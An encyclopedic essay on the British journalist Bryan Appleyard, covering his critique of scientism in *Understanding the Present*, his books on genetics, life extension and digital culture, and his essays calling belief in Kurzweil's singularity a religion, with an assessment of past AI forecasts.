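# Bryan Appleyard: Sunday Times journalist and critic of technological utopianism

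## Newspaper career and the 1992 attack on the authority of science

Bryan Appleyard (born 1951) is a British journalist and author who writes mainly for The Sunday Times. He is not a scientist or an engineer. His views on artificial intelligence are of interest because he has criticised people's hopes for science and technology for more than thirty years, to a large general readership, and because readers can now check what he wrote about machines against what machines do.

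Several terms recur in Appleyard's criticism. Technological utopianism is the belief that technology will remove the main ills of human life, sometimes including death. Scientism is the view that science is the only real source of knowledge, including knowledge about how to live. Transhumanism is the movement to overcome human biological limits, such as ageing and death, through technology. A superintelligence is a machine far more intelligent than any human. The singularity is a predicted point at which self-improving machines change human life beyond recognition; the American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it in 2045. Appleyard's later essays compare belief in the singularity with religion, but he began by criticising scientism in a book about how Galileo and Newton changed European thought.

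After Bolton School and King's College, Cambridge, Appleyard trained on the Wimbledon News, reported for United Newspapers and joined the financial desk of The Times in the late 1970s. In an interview for News UK's *Bryan Appleyard*, he recalled asking Harold Evans, who edited The Times in 1981 and 1982, to make him Deputy Arts Editor. Evans agreed on condition that he also work as Night News Editor. RCW Literary Agency's *Bryan Appleyard*, his agents' biography of him, lists him as Financial News Editor and Deputy Arts Editor until 1984; both posts were at The Times. He has worked freelance for The Sunday Times, a separate paper, writing features and, in the early 1990s, a column on science and philosophy. Some accounts confuse the two papers, and one American reviewer wrongly called him Science Editor of the "London Times". He has also written for The Independent, the New York Times, Vanity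 Fair, the Spectator and the New Statesman.

The British Press Awards named him Feature Writer of the Year three times and Interviewer of the Year once. He had won all three feature awards by 2007, when he judged a poetry competition and its note on him, IBPC's *Bryan Appleyard*, listed them. In 2019 he received a CBE for services to the arts and journalism. His early books were about the arts: *The Culture Club* (1984), a biography of the architect Richard Rogers (1986) and *The Pleasures of Peace* (1989), on art and imagination in postwar Britain.

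### The argument of *Understanding the Present*

*Understanding the Present: Science and the Soul of Modern Man* came out in May 1992 and sold very well in England. According to Bob Fitter's *Undermining the Present?* (Philosophy Now, 1995), the book starts from the premise that science so pervades modern society that nobody can understand the society without understanding the science. Most of the book is a history meant to lead the reader from that premise to the much stronger conclusion that "we must resist".

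Popularisers such as Carl Sagan and Jacob Bronowski had described science as a single ascent from stone tools to Newton. According to Leonard Antal's review *Understanding The Present*, the fullest summary among the reviews, Appleyard denies that there was any such ascent. Farming, metalworking and the wheel were technology, which gave people power over things without changing their idea of their own place in the world. Europeans who accepted Aristotle's physics and Thomas Aquinas's theology believed they lived at the centre of a creation that God had made for a purpose, and a single account explained both how the heavens moved and how people ought to behave.

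Appleyard dates the break to 1609, when Galileo turned a telescope on the sky. Newton then described a cosmos that runs by laws and needed God only to start it. Descartes separated mind from matter, and Darwin and Freud extended the new kind of explanation to human beings. Anthony Campbell (2000), in *Science and the Soul of Modern Man*, notes that Appleyard emphasizes Newton's devoutness and his years of work on alchemy; Newton's successors kept only his mechanics. In Appleyard's account, people lost moral guidance when they exchanged a system that offered it alongside physical explanation for one that offers only the explanation. Fitter explains that guidance and explanation went together because, under the old system, nobody could doubt the God who made the world without also doubting the God who made it good.

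Appleyard thinks that the success of science also undermined other sources of moral guidance. Astronomers' predictions came true and engineers' machines ran, and because science "works", people began to judge every other claim to knowledge against it. He describes this as a trick in which scientists first say that their method can answer only certain kinds of question, then treat those as the only legitimate questions. By that standard, moral and religious convictions count only as opinions.

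Appleyard then turns to politics. If convictions are only opinions, he argues, a liberal state has no ground for preferring one to another, and public arguments end in "We agree to differ", a phrase Scott London's 1997 review quotes from the book. Appleyard objects that actual people "live unliberal lives", with loyalties and values that they do not hold as mere preferences. He also complains that people increasingly assume every problem has a technical solution. This complaint takes up little of the 1992 book, but it connects his case against scientism to technological utopianism. Antal also finds in these pages a forecast that liberal democracy will decline irreversibly and that any society that imports Western technology will import the decay with it. Medicine makes abortion accessible and biology makes genetic engineering possible, but neither provides moral guidance on their use.

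Antal contrasts this with Jonathan Rauch's argument in *Kindly Inquisitors* (1993) that the public testing of claims holds a tolerant society together by letting people who disagree reach an honest consensus. Antal suggests that Appleyard would probably answer that scientists keep revising their results, and that a group whose beliefs have lost will suspect the judges of rigging the test. That is a fair point, but the losers in religious disputes suspected the same and worse. A shared Christian picture of the world did not prevent Europe's wars of religion, and Appleyard needs some reason to think that the old consensus was as peaceful as he implies.

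He then considers what might restore meaning. He calls environmentalism "a religion of rejection", a phrase quoted in the Kirkus review of *Understanding the Present*. He argues that it teaches good housekeeping, which people do not die for, and invites human beings to return to a nature that they stand outside. Orthodox religion, in his view, has been conceding ground to sceptics for three hundred years and will continue to do so. He says liberal theologians keep the peace by pretending that there is no conflict, whereas he thinks science contradicts religion as surely as Judaism contradicts Islam. Finally, he considers the hope that physics itself might become spiritual. The physicist Fritjof Capra had claimed to find in modern physics what Eastern mystics taught. Appleyard replies that similar wording does not make two doctrines the same, and that a faith resting on today's theory will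 fall when physicists replace that theory. Campbell, who rejects most of the book, agrees with him on this point.

Appleyard eventually finds a way out in the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein argued that a word cannot get its meaning from a private sensation that only the speaker can inspect, because there would then be no difference between using the word correctly and merely seeming to. Meaning needs a shared practice, and people have many such practices, or "language games", including praying, promising, joking and measuring. Appleyard concludes that science is one of the things people do, a "convention", and that a human life is the sum of all its activities and cannot be reduced to any one of them. He calls accepting this the "humbling" of science.

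The ending is attractive but hard to reconcile with the chapters before it. If science is one practice among many, with its own questions, it cannot contradict religion in the way that one creed contradicts another. If it does contradict religion, then scientists and believers are describing the same world, and calling one description a convention does not remove the conflict. A hostile reviewer used Galileo to make this point, likening Appleyard to the churchmen who accepted a moving Earth as a useful fiction for calendar makers, so long as nobody called it true. Fitter also saw the difficulty but was more patient with it, reasoning that everyone who lives with science has the same problem. Campbell lost track of the argument here. Appleyard himself admits that "culture", the word meant to cover everything wider than science, has a tendency to "a fatal vagueness in use".

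### Was the book "dangerous"?

The most often repeated story about the book is that the journal Nature called it "dangerous". The story comes not from publicity but from a column by the physicist Chet Raymo, the hostile reviewer who brought up Galileo. In Science Musings' *Is science really necessary*, dated 14 September 1992, four months after the book was published, Raymo reports that Nature's editors pronounced it "dangerous" and an "assault upon reason". By his account, their objection was largely about who would use the book: it played into the hands of politicians who blame social ills on the decline of religious values, and who are often the same politicians who grudge money for pure science. Later tellings leave this reason out, including London's in 1997, which also changes the phrase to "assault on reason". The publisher's own copy, Penguin Random House's *Understanding the Present*,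 has only "explosively controversial" and a line about the anger of scientists. Nature's exact wording remains a little uncertain because the source is Raymo's column, not the editorial itself.

George Walden, a Conservative MP and former science minister, praised the book in the Daily Telegraph just as the serving minister, William Waldegrave, began work on a White Paper on science. According to *Willie and his wicked goblin*, Appleyard's (1994) article in The Independent, some scientists concluded that he was the agent of a Tory plot to cut research funding, and Waldegrave rushed into print to denounce both him and Walden. The physicist Steven Weinberg then mentioned the episode in *Dreams of a Final Theory*. In the chapter *Against Philosophy*, Weinberg worried that radical critics of science have almost no effect on scientists but may influence the outsiders on whom scientists depend.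 Appleyard's objection that Walden had left office long before writing the article is a useful correction. But Appleyard also says that the sentence he quotes from Weinberg was taken to prove the plot, and it hardly does so, since it mentions a minister's approval of the book but no conspiracy.

The biologist Lewis Wolpert answered Appleyard the next day in *While Willie promotes, his 'wicked goblin' denigrates* (Wolpert, 1994). He diagnosed "folie de grandeur" and said no sane scientist thought Appleyard was a government agent. His serious complaint was that Appleyard did his best to put the public, especially the young, off science.

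The philosopher of science Ian Hacking addressed that charge when he reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in the month it appeared. His review, *His Father The Engineer* (Hacking, 1992), starts from the same distrust of science that alarmed Nature. Hacking observed that research still had plenty of money, even in Britain after Thatcher, but lacked students, and that laboratories in the United States were filling their places with people from China, Korea and India. He doubted that older people's scepticism had much to do with young people's choices. If he was right, Appleyard's bestseller was unlikely to turn many students away from physics.

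The book had a warmer reception outside the laboratories. Kirkus Reviews called it "an old argument" but admired the intelligence and passion with which Appleyard made it. Publishers Weekly's *Understanding the Present* (1993) found his case against Bertrand Russell and Bronowski "often persuasive". The argument was indeed old, and a later scholarly survey, *Science Under Attack*, groups the book with Herbert Marcuse's *One Dimensional Man* and Theodore Roszak's *Where the Wasteland Ends* as popular expressions of a Romantic opposition to scientific rationality. Raymo thought Appleyard was a newer kind of critic, one who knew the history and philosophy of science better than most scientists do, and suspected that this annoyed Nature's editors more than anything in the argument.

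### From giving no values to destroying them

Appleyard and Wolpert agree on more than their tone suggests. Wolpert's letter describes science as being "about understanding, not about moral values", and Wolpert (1996), in *Hypotheses*, lists ethics among the areas to which science can make no contribution. Appleyard starts from the same premise, but they disagree about what follows from it. The absence of moral values from science does not by itself show that science destroys them, so that conclusion needs a further premise.

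Science could undermine the old values if they rested on a factual claim that it disproved. If people believed that they mattered because the Earth stands at the centre of creation, then Galileo did take something from them. Raymo concedes that everything learned since Galileo suggests that human beings are an accidental and fleeting part of the universe. But this undermines only the values that depended on the discarded claim. Raymo's counterexample is Einstein, who rejected traditional theology and remained a man of deep moral principle. Richard Dawkins gave Appleyard another in a conversation that Campbell quotes, saying "But so what?" after allowing that the universe may be bleak, cold and empty.

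Appleyard's wider claim, that science dissolves values in general, depends on scientism, the belief that all knowledge is scientific. Only someone who already holds that belief will conclude that there is nothing to know about cruelty because physics doesn't cover it. Claremont Review of Books' *A review of On Being* states the well-known objection that scientism fails its own test, since the thesis that all real knowledge is scientific is metaphysics and not a scientific result. Appleyard could welcome this objection because it supports his view that the claims made for science are too large. But it also means that a philosophical belief about science, rather than science itself, dissolves values. Fitter drew the same distinction, between the methods of science and the "fawning attitude" that people take towards them, and suggested that the attitude might be the corrosive part.

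Appleyard's prose tends to hide the difference between science and scientists. He writes that "Science, quietly and inexplicitly, is talking us into abandoning ourselves," but science is a method of inquiry, and only people can talk us into something. Evidence could support or weaken his claim if it were about what scientists say and what the public believes.

Appleyard has a case about what scientists say. By his account, Waldegrave had defended science as neutral and value-free. Appleyard asked why, if so, Dawkins was touring the country abusing religion, Stephen Hawking was writing about the mind of God and Peter Atkins was attacking every other form of knowledge. These prominent people were speaking in the name of science on matters that Wolpert placed outside it. The evidence about what the public believes is thinner and points against Appleyard. Campbell cites a survey from around 2000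 in which 69 per cent of British people said they believed in the soul, 25 per cent said they did not and 6 per cent did not know. Belief in a soul is not the same as moral confidence, so the survey is not conclusive, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public relies on science for all questions of truth.

Waldegrave (1994), in *National Science Week*, also argues from history that the great bursts of scientific energy, in fifth-century Athens, Renaissance Italy and Queen Anne's England, coincided with bursts in the other arts. One would not expect this if science drained a culture of meaning. Appleyard could reply that Athens and most of the Renaissance came before Galileo, and so before science as he defines it, but England in Newton's day is harder for him to explain away. In print he instead replied that if science is good for society, as Waldegrave had said, it cannot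 be morally neutral. This argument fails because penicillin has no moral content yet does a great deal of good.

Appleyard denied being against science in a radio broadcast shortly before the book appeared, and at more length in the Independent article. There he wrote that science "should be better and more widely taught in schools", that smart culture was unhealthily biased towards the arts, and that he would rather spend eternity watching Horizon, the BBC's science series, than The Late Show, its arts programme. He explained that he objected to the dominance of science, and would have objected to literary criticism if it had been equally dominant. There is no reason to doubt him, but his position had softened. By 1994 he was calling the dominance of science "potentially damaging", whereas in 1992 he had said that it had already done "appalling spiritual damage" and that the time to resist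 was now. Readers could reasonably have taken the book for an attack on science as such.

### "Conscious" machines

Artificial intelligence is a minor topic in *Understanding the Present*. In London's review, excerpted in Follow the Credits' *Understanding the present*, Appleyard is "especially wary" of those who believe a Theory of Everything is possible, including Sagan and physicists such as Hawking, and of the champions of AI who are trying to build "conscious" machines. The pairing fits his argument, because a final theory would complete the scientific account of the outside world, and a conscious machine would extend that account to the self by showing that engineers could assemble one from parts. He thinks the self is the one thing scientists cannot reach, a belief he rests on subjective experience and, as Raymo complains, on an act of faith.

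Appleyard's use of Wittgenstein is awkward here, because the argument against private language counts against treating the mind as an inner object that only its owner can see, which is roughly the picture that a defender of the unreachable self would like to keep. Campbell was surprised that Appleyard also praises Daniel Dennett, a thorough materialist about the mind, and attributed this to a shared dislike of Descartes. So the book contains two grounds for doubting that a machine could be conscious. If consciousness is something inward that no science can describe, no engineer could know how to build it or tell whether they had. If instead words such as "thinks" and "feels" get their meaning from a shared human life, the doubt is whether a machine could ever take part in that life enough for the words to apply, and the answer might change as people come to live with machines.

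Both grounds concern consciousness, and neither is a reason to expect a machine to fail at a particular task, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem.

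## Books on immortality and the computer age, 1998 to 2011

Appleyard's interest in genetics led him to the transhumanists. In *Understanding the Present* he had complained that scientists leave no room for the self, and by the late 1990s he feared that geneticists were about to alter it. The opening chapter of *Brave New Worlds* (1998) is about the hazards of forecasting, but it also touches on his two later subjects, computers and immortality. He cites the film *2001*, with its self-conscious computer, as an example of excessive expectations, and remarks that research on artificial intelligence has been "stalled for twenty years", an odd claim a year after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. A few pages later he notes that cancer cells and the stem cells in bone marrow can divide indefinitely, and concludes that immortality is "no longer completely unthinkable".

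Appleyard mainly argues in *Brave New Worlds* that parents choosing among embryos could bring back eugenics without any government ordering it. When the American edition appeared in August 1998, Kirkus Reviews found such fears familiar in its review, also titled *Brave New Worlds*. The Independent's *The free market takes over where Hitler left off* replied that if parents aborted foetuses carrying a gene for homosexuality, the fault would lie in how society viewed homosexuals. *Aliens: Why They Are Here* followed in 2005. According to The Independent's review, *Aliens*, its central idea is that people need other eyes to see themselves with, and invent them where there are none. The book covers manufactured aliens as well as visitors from space. David Hughes, in the Spectator, thought Appleyard wrote about them with an "oddly credulous" relish. His next book drew a harsher version of that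 complaint.

### *How to Live Forever or Die Trying*

For *How to Live Forever or Die Trying* (2007), Appleyard went to conferences and American research institutes to meet people who hoped to abolish death. *Death, be not proud* (Leith, 2007) gives the fullest account of them. Bruce Klein of the Immortality Institute wanted to conquer "the blight of involuntary death", which he compared to a silent tsunami that kills 100,000 people a day. Ray Kurzweil called nature "dramatically suboptimal". Aubrey de Grey, a Cambridge computer scientist who had turned to the study of ageing, proposed treating it as an engineering problem and called his approach Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). Appleyard also looked at Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope that someone will revive them. According to *Wake me up in a hundred years* (Conrad, 2007), Alcor charged $150,000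 for a whole body and about £40,000 for a head.

De Grey hopes that a treatment that repaired some of the damage of ageing might give a patient twenty more years, during which researchers might develop a better one. If medicine adds at least a year of remaining life for every year that passes, the patient never gets any closer to dying of old age. De Grey calls this pace "escape velocity". Leith was 46 and could expect to reach 80, so he had 34 years left. If medicine added a year every year, he would always have 34 years left. If it added only four months a year, his remaining time would shrink by eight months a year and run out after 51 years, when he was 97.

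Life expectancy at birth in developed countries nearly doubled in the twentieth century, rising by roughly four months a year. Most of that gain came from preventing deaths among the young, and it cannot be repeated now that few children die of infections. Appleyard knew this, and in *Brave New Worlds* he had dismissed as "straight-line thinking" the hope that the rise would simply continue. He overstated the case when he claimed that people who reached sixty could expect only a few months more than in 1900, since the real gain was several years. But his caution was sound, because escape velocity, at which life expectancy rises by a year every year, requires progress about three times as fast.

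It also requires ageing to be something that medicine can repair. Appleyard visited the British biologist Tom Kirkwood, who argued against the common belief that evolution programmed death into the body so that the old make way for the young. In the wild, predators, hunger, cold and infection kill most animals before they grow old. A gene that killed its carrier at an advanced age would rarely take effect, so natural selection would not favour it. Selection also does little to maintain the body beyond the age an animal is likely to reach. Repairs use energy that could go into growth and offspring, so an animal that uses a lot of energy preparing its body for an old age it won't reach leaves fewer descendants. Bodies therefore repair themselves well enough to reproduce, and unrepaired faults accumulate.

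Appleyard concluded from this that "we do not die, we are killed", the line Leith admired most. He added that this "changes everything", which goes too far. Researchers might find a way to switch off a death programme if there were one, but without one they have to learn to repair many kinds of damage. The immortal cells Appleyard mentions are a weak precedent, since a cancer that keeps dividing usually kills the body it lives in. Hydra, small freshwater animals that seem not to age, are a better one.

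Even a person who never aged could die in a car crash or a fight, so Appleyard speaks of "medical immortality", a life without death from ageing or disease. The American biologist Steven Austad had calculated that people might live 1,200 years on average if they stopped ageing. His estimate assumes that everyone keeps the risk of dying found at about age 11, when it is lowest, after the dangers of early childhood and before the body starts to decline. If the chance of dying in any year is *p*, the average lifespan is 1/*p* years, just as rolling a six takes six rolls of a die on average. An average of 1,200 years therefore corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 in 1,200, or about 0.08 per cent. At that risk, about 8 per cent of people would die in their first century and half within about 830 years, while 5 per cent would live past 3,600.

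The answer depends heavily on whose death rate one uses. Researchers repeated the exercise with recent figures in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (2026). Freezing the death rate of Swiss eight-year-olds gave a median lifespan of 10,395 years, more than twelve times the median that Austad's figure implies. Freezing the rate at age 20 gave 1,992 years. Twenty-year-olds have barely begun to age, but they drive and take risks, and a society of medical immortals would consist mostly of adults. The researchers also argue that mutations building up in the body's cells limit human life anyway. Austad's calculation estimates lifespan at a constant risk of death but does not explain how to keep that risk constant.

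### A thousand years of memories

Appleyard doubted that people would enjoy greatly extended lives. After a thousand years, someone might have nothing in common with the person they were at the start, which makes it hard to say that the same person has survived. But a woman of eighty may share few memories or opinions with the girl she was at eight, and nobody thinks that the girl died. If a person can survive that much gradual change in seventy years, it is not obvious why seven hundred should be different. The worry does still count against one common motive for wanting to live for ever, the hope of preserving oneself as one is now, because a person would change too much over so long a life.

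He also pictured a retirement home full of ancient people who look about twenty-eight, "staring vacantly at nothing in particular". A Guardian reviewer, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Another "Live Forever or Die Trying" Review*, objected that the very long-lived characters in Iain M. Banks's and Peter F. Hamilton's novels do not seem bored. The novels and the retirement home are equally weak evidence, because a writer can make imaginary people enjoy or tire of anything. Klein's wording suggests a better reply. He wanted to abolish *involuntary* death, so anyone who had had enough of life could still choose to die.

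The social worries are more concrete. Appleyard expected the old to become so rich that they would price the young out of the market. At 2 per cent a year above inflation, £10,000 grows to about £3.8 million in three hundred years. Rich families and foundations already hold wealth for centuries, and governments can tax it, but death regularly divides fortunes among heirs, and medical immortality would end that. Immortals might also fear prison less, since twenty years is a quarter of an eighty-year life but a sixtieth of a 1,200-year one. Courts could impose longer terms, though, and someone with a thousand healthy years ahead has far more to lose from a life sentence. Appleyard also feared crowding, and joked that the developed world already had "a major death shortage".

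Neither prospect is attractive. Alexander Waugh, in *On and On and On*, thought this explained the whole industry, because people do not much want to live for ever but also do not want to die.

### The charge of credulity

Leith called the book "serious, frightening, at times brilliant" and found the science "scarily plausible". Six days later Connor (2007), in *How to Live Forever or Die Trying, by Bryan Appleyard*, accused Appleyard of being unable to tell evidence-based speculation from wishful thinking. Connor, the science editor of The Independent, began with Appleyard's analogy that mechanics can keep an old car going indefinitely by replacing its parts, and that to deny the same of humans is "to imply that there is something special about them". This is surprising from Appleyard, whose first attack on scientism rested on the belief that humans are special. Connor answered that a single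 cell is millions of times more complex than a car, and that any one of the body's billions of cells can turn cancerous and bring down the rest.

De Grey has a reply to this, and his present organisation still makes it with the help of the car. In LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, the foundation concedes that metabolism is too intricate to redesign safely, but argues that the damage it causes falls into a manageable number of types, which doctors could repair from time to time without understanding everything that produced them. The reply is coherent. Only experiments can show whether it is true, and Connor's point was that de Grey had none to show. (The printed sentence has one negative too many and says the opposite.)

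Connor also complained that Appleyard gave de Grey's ideas less than two pages while leaving the impression that many distinguished scientists expected lifespans of several centuries. In fact 28 specialists, including Austad and Kirkwood, had signed Warner, Anderson and colleagues' *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (2005), which said that plans to "engineer" the body to prevent ageing indefinitely did not have "the remotest chance of success". So the scientists who supplied Appleyard with the 1,200-year lifespan and the argument against a death programme had publicly rejected de Grey's plans more than a year before the book came out. Their views were consistent, because a biologist can believe that evolution does not rule out much longer lives and also that nobody knows how to bring them about.

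On de Grey, then, Connor was right. He was less fair to Appleyard, who admitted that he was not qualified to judge the science and whose worries about identity or wealth require only that medical immortality be possible one day. Conrad, reading the same book, thought the experts in it were "shysters". The two reviewers could differ so widely because Appleyard tends to state the claims he fears at full strength. A philosopher of science had noticed this habit in 1998, complaining in The Independent's *Drawing repellent conclusions* that Appleyard was so eager to damn genetics that he accepted its most extreme claims, and was in danger of "giving the game to the enemy". A critic of technological utopianism who believes the utopians' forecasts can no longer make the easiest objection, that the technology may not work.

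De Grey has since gained some academic standing. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025) treats his programme as one of two prominent frameworks for research on ageing. The first large study by his LEV Foundation combined four treatments in 1,000 middle-aged mice and raised average lifespan without greatly extending the maximum. *Progress at LEVF* (2025) gives 2028 as the likely date for significant results from a larger study.

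### *The Brain Is Wider Than the Sky*

In 2007 Appleyard wrote about people who hoped to go beyond human limits. In *The Brain Is Wider Than the Sky* (2011), he argued that people were making themselves less than human for the convenience of machines. The title comes from a poem by Emily Dickinson, who writes that the brain can easily contain the sky "and You - beside". The book returns to Kurzweil, who predicts that computers will surpass human intelligence, and Appleyard is again sceptical.

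Appleyard's everyday example is the call-centre menu. A caller whose problem would take a few sentences to explain has to pick the closest of several numbered options, and any details that don't fit are lost. His publisher, Orion Books, says such exchanges make people "machine readable", and that social networks do the same by reducing their members to purchases and preferences. According to the review *We are not gadgets*, Appleyard suspects this happened because engineers failed to build machines in the image of people, and people then began to adapt themselves to the machines. He draws on Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who had turned against much of the digital culture he helped to create.

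Appleyard lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging scanner to find out whether researchers could map creativity. These scanners track changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where nerve cells are busy. Researchers must first turn creativity into a task that a person can do while lying still, and the resulting picture shows where activity rose while the person had an idea, but not the idea itself. Appleyard objects when neuroscientists treat such pictures as a sign that they have nearly explained the mind. Engineers take a similar shortcut when they call a computer "human equivalent" because it matches the brain's estimated speed. They often give that speed in petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand million million calculations a second). Speed is a poor measure of a mind, since a fast computer with no useful program does nothing of interest.

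Appleyard contrasts all this with art and literature, which he thinks show people to themselves in ways that machines never can. A David Hockney drawing or a Dickinson poem is good evidence that a list of someone's purchases leaves out most of the person, but it is no evidence that brains work by anything other than physical processes, or that no machine could draw. Hockney is also an awkward example, because by 2011 he was happily drawing on an iPhone and an iPad, and nobody thought the devices had simplified him.

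Reviewers disagreed about whether these materials form a coherent book. *We are not gadgets* is largely admiring, although its reviewer sometimes wondered what a finely tuned paragraph had to do with neuroscience. The sociologist Steve Fuller, quoted in The Nile's *The Brain is Wider Than the Sky by Bryan Appleyard*, called the book "literate and sensitive". Daniels (2011), in *The Brain is Wider Than the Sky by Bryan Appleyard*, shared most of Appleyard's opinions but found that the chapters did not cohere and that readers had to work out the central theme for themselves. This may be partly because Appleyard argues both that machines cannot match human minds and that people are adapting themselves to machines, and evidence for one claim does little to support the other.

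Appleyard argues that machines cannot match minds mainly because scientists understand so little about the brain. Each advance, he says, shows it to be more extraordinary than anyone had thought. Daniels agreed that neuroscientists had not "plucked out the heart of our mystery", but he doubted that this meant they never would. Lord Kelvin thought physics nearly complete just before its greatest advances in a century, and the surgeon Sir John Erichsen thought the same of surgery shortly before antisepsis transformed it. Daniels also noticed that Appleyard's inquiries brought him to the conclusion he had started from. Engineers might also build a machine that does what a mind does without first explaining the brain, just as they built aircraft without first understanding how birds fly. Bad telephone menus are even weaker evidence, since a menu is a short list of branches somebody wrote in advance.

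The claim that people adapt to machines has better support, because anyone can observe it. Daniels, who was not fond of gadgets, saw people in cafés texting absent friends instead of talking to those with them. He admitted that he grew anxious when parted from his email, though he had once spent months in remote places without contacting anybody. Appleyard's most serious example is the financial crisis of 2008, which he blames on mathematically gifted young men who mistook their equations for an understanding of markets. As an example of such a mistake, Daniels explains that pooling bad loans makes them safer only if borrowers default independently. If a hundred borrowers each have a 5 per cent chance of defaulting independently, more than twenty defaults will almost never happen, but if they all depend on the same house prices, there may be a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. The bankers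 had simplified the world to suit the calculation, but an equation that allowed for shared risks would have revealed the danger, so the episode does not show that mathematics cannot describe markets.

It is harder to establish whether such habits change people permanently. A caller who presses three has simplified a message, but the effect may end with the call. Clerks were using paper forms to fit people into fixed categories long before there were computers. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a collection reviewed alongside Appleyard's book, thought that computers were mostly adapting to people. The web took off when graphical interfaces made it easier to use, and designers were moving on to speech and gesture. On this view, the phone menu was a temporary flaw of poor machines. Callers can now explain a problem to a computer in ordinary sentences, which supports Pinker's view.

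Lanier's version of the complaint is harder to answer with better engineering. He argues that people lower their standards to make machines seem clever. If he is right, people might come to believe that a machine matches a human mind partly because they expect less of minds than they used to. The risk is greatest where human judgement is the only test, as with friendship or conversation, and much smaller where there is an independent check, such as whether a program runs.

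## The singularity as a religion: essays of 2014 and 2016

In 2014 Appleyard returned to Ray Kurzweil in two magazine essays. The first appeared in the New Statesman in April and is about futurology. Google had hired Kurzweil to work on machine learning and language processing. This surprised Appleyard, who had declined to review Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind* because he thought it "plainly silly". The second, *The sheer stupidity of artificial intelligence* (Appleyard, 2014), appeared in the Spectator in July and is about the singularity itself. In both he calls belief in the singularity a religion and dismisses the forecast behind it. He was less dismissive by 2016, when he wrote the preface to an academic book on the subject.

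### The failed forecasts

Appleyard writes in the New Statesman that futurologists are "almost always wrong", and some of his examples are better than others. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. That didn't happen, but Ehrlich was not a technological utopian. He was wrong partly because he underestimated technology, as plant breeders and farmers raised harvests faster than he expected. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) warned that rapid change would cause psychological breakdown and social paralysis, which Appleyard finds "not an obvious feature of the Facebook generation". Toffler's predictions are hard to test, though. Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future*, which graded old predictions about the early twenty-first century, left him out because he carefully avoided making definite ones.

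Appleyard thinks the most significant errors concerned artificial intelligence. He quotes Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, as predicting in 1956 that machines would within twenty years be able to do "any work a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates the sentence to 1960 and explains that Simon was distinguishing what machines could do from what employers would use them for. Even if a machine outperforms people at every job, employers profit most by using it where its lead is greatest and leaving the rest to people. Simon therefore expected people to keep work such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level intelligence. But the claim about what machines could do was still false in 1980, so Appleyard is right that the prediction failed,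 although he misdates it.

He also quotes Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved "within a generation". Appleyard transposes two words and leaves out a clause that makes the original sentence bolder, in which Minsky says that "few compartments of intellect" will remain beyond machines.

Not all computer scientists shared Simon and Minsky's expectations. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty. A prediction can also be wrong about the date but right about the outcome. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, but anyone who had concluded in 1967 that it would never happen would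 have been more wrong than Simon.

In the Spectator Appleyard says that Kurzweil's forecasts have been "more often wrong than right". Kurzweil put his accuracy at 86 per cent in 2010. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) credits him with some successes, including predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000 and in 1999 that drones would be commonplace in war by 2009. Others have graded him more harshly. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, checked a Wikipedia list of his predictions and found 7 per cent of them accurate. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, asked volunteers to assess him and thought the results "surprisingly good", but found his self-assessment very inaccurate. Later, 34 volunteers graded 105 predictions he made in 1999 about 2019, and about half of their verdicts were "false". The score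 depends on which predictions the graders choose and how strictly they read them, but Appleyard's description is closer to these results than Kurzweil's 86 per cent.

Luu also explains how some of the errors arose. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually, the pace de Grey calls escape velocity. The true gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil was giving the date as 2029, which was thirteen years away rather than ten. This is better evidence for Appleyard than anything about Ehrlich or Toffler, because it shows Kurzweil, the forecaster he is attacking, repeating a method that had failed.

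Appleyard calls himself "anti-futurology", yet he predicts that "none of these things is likely to happen". Armstrong and colleagues count any testable statement about future AI as a prediction, including that it will not arrive, and they warn that prominent journalists are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else. They also reported that experts had predicted when AI would arrive no better than non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error. A poor record among futurologists is a reason to be unsure about the future of AI, but Appleyard was confident in his prediction.

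### "The Rapture for geeks"

In the New Statesman, Appleyard calls Kurzweil's beliefs "structurally identical" to those of some American Protestants, who expect God soon to take the elect up to heaven in the Rapture and leave everyone else to suffer the Tribulation until Christ returns. In Kurzweil's version, the blessed build an intelligent computer that gives them eternal life, either in their present bodies or by uploading them into itself, and the great day is always close. Three months later, in the Spectator, Appleyard says only "structurally similar", but he extends the comparison by making Kurzweil the Abraham of the faith, "or perhaps John the Baptist", and the machine a god that may save people or kill them. He also quotes the lines "Death is optional. God is technological." from the creed of the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist group.

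He credits part of this to Jaron Lanier, who had written in *First Church of Robotics* (Lanier, 2010) of "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture". Scholars had noticed the resemblance too. Geraci, who studies religion and technology, finds that popular writers on robotics and AI mostly reject the God of the Bible but borrow biblical themes of salvation, which give their books cultural authority. *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI*, from The Frailest Thing, cites the historian David Noble against Lanier. Noble thought that this "religion of technology" was much older than Silicon Valley.

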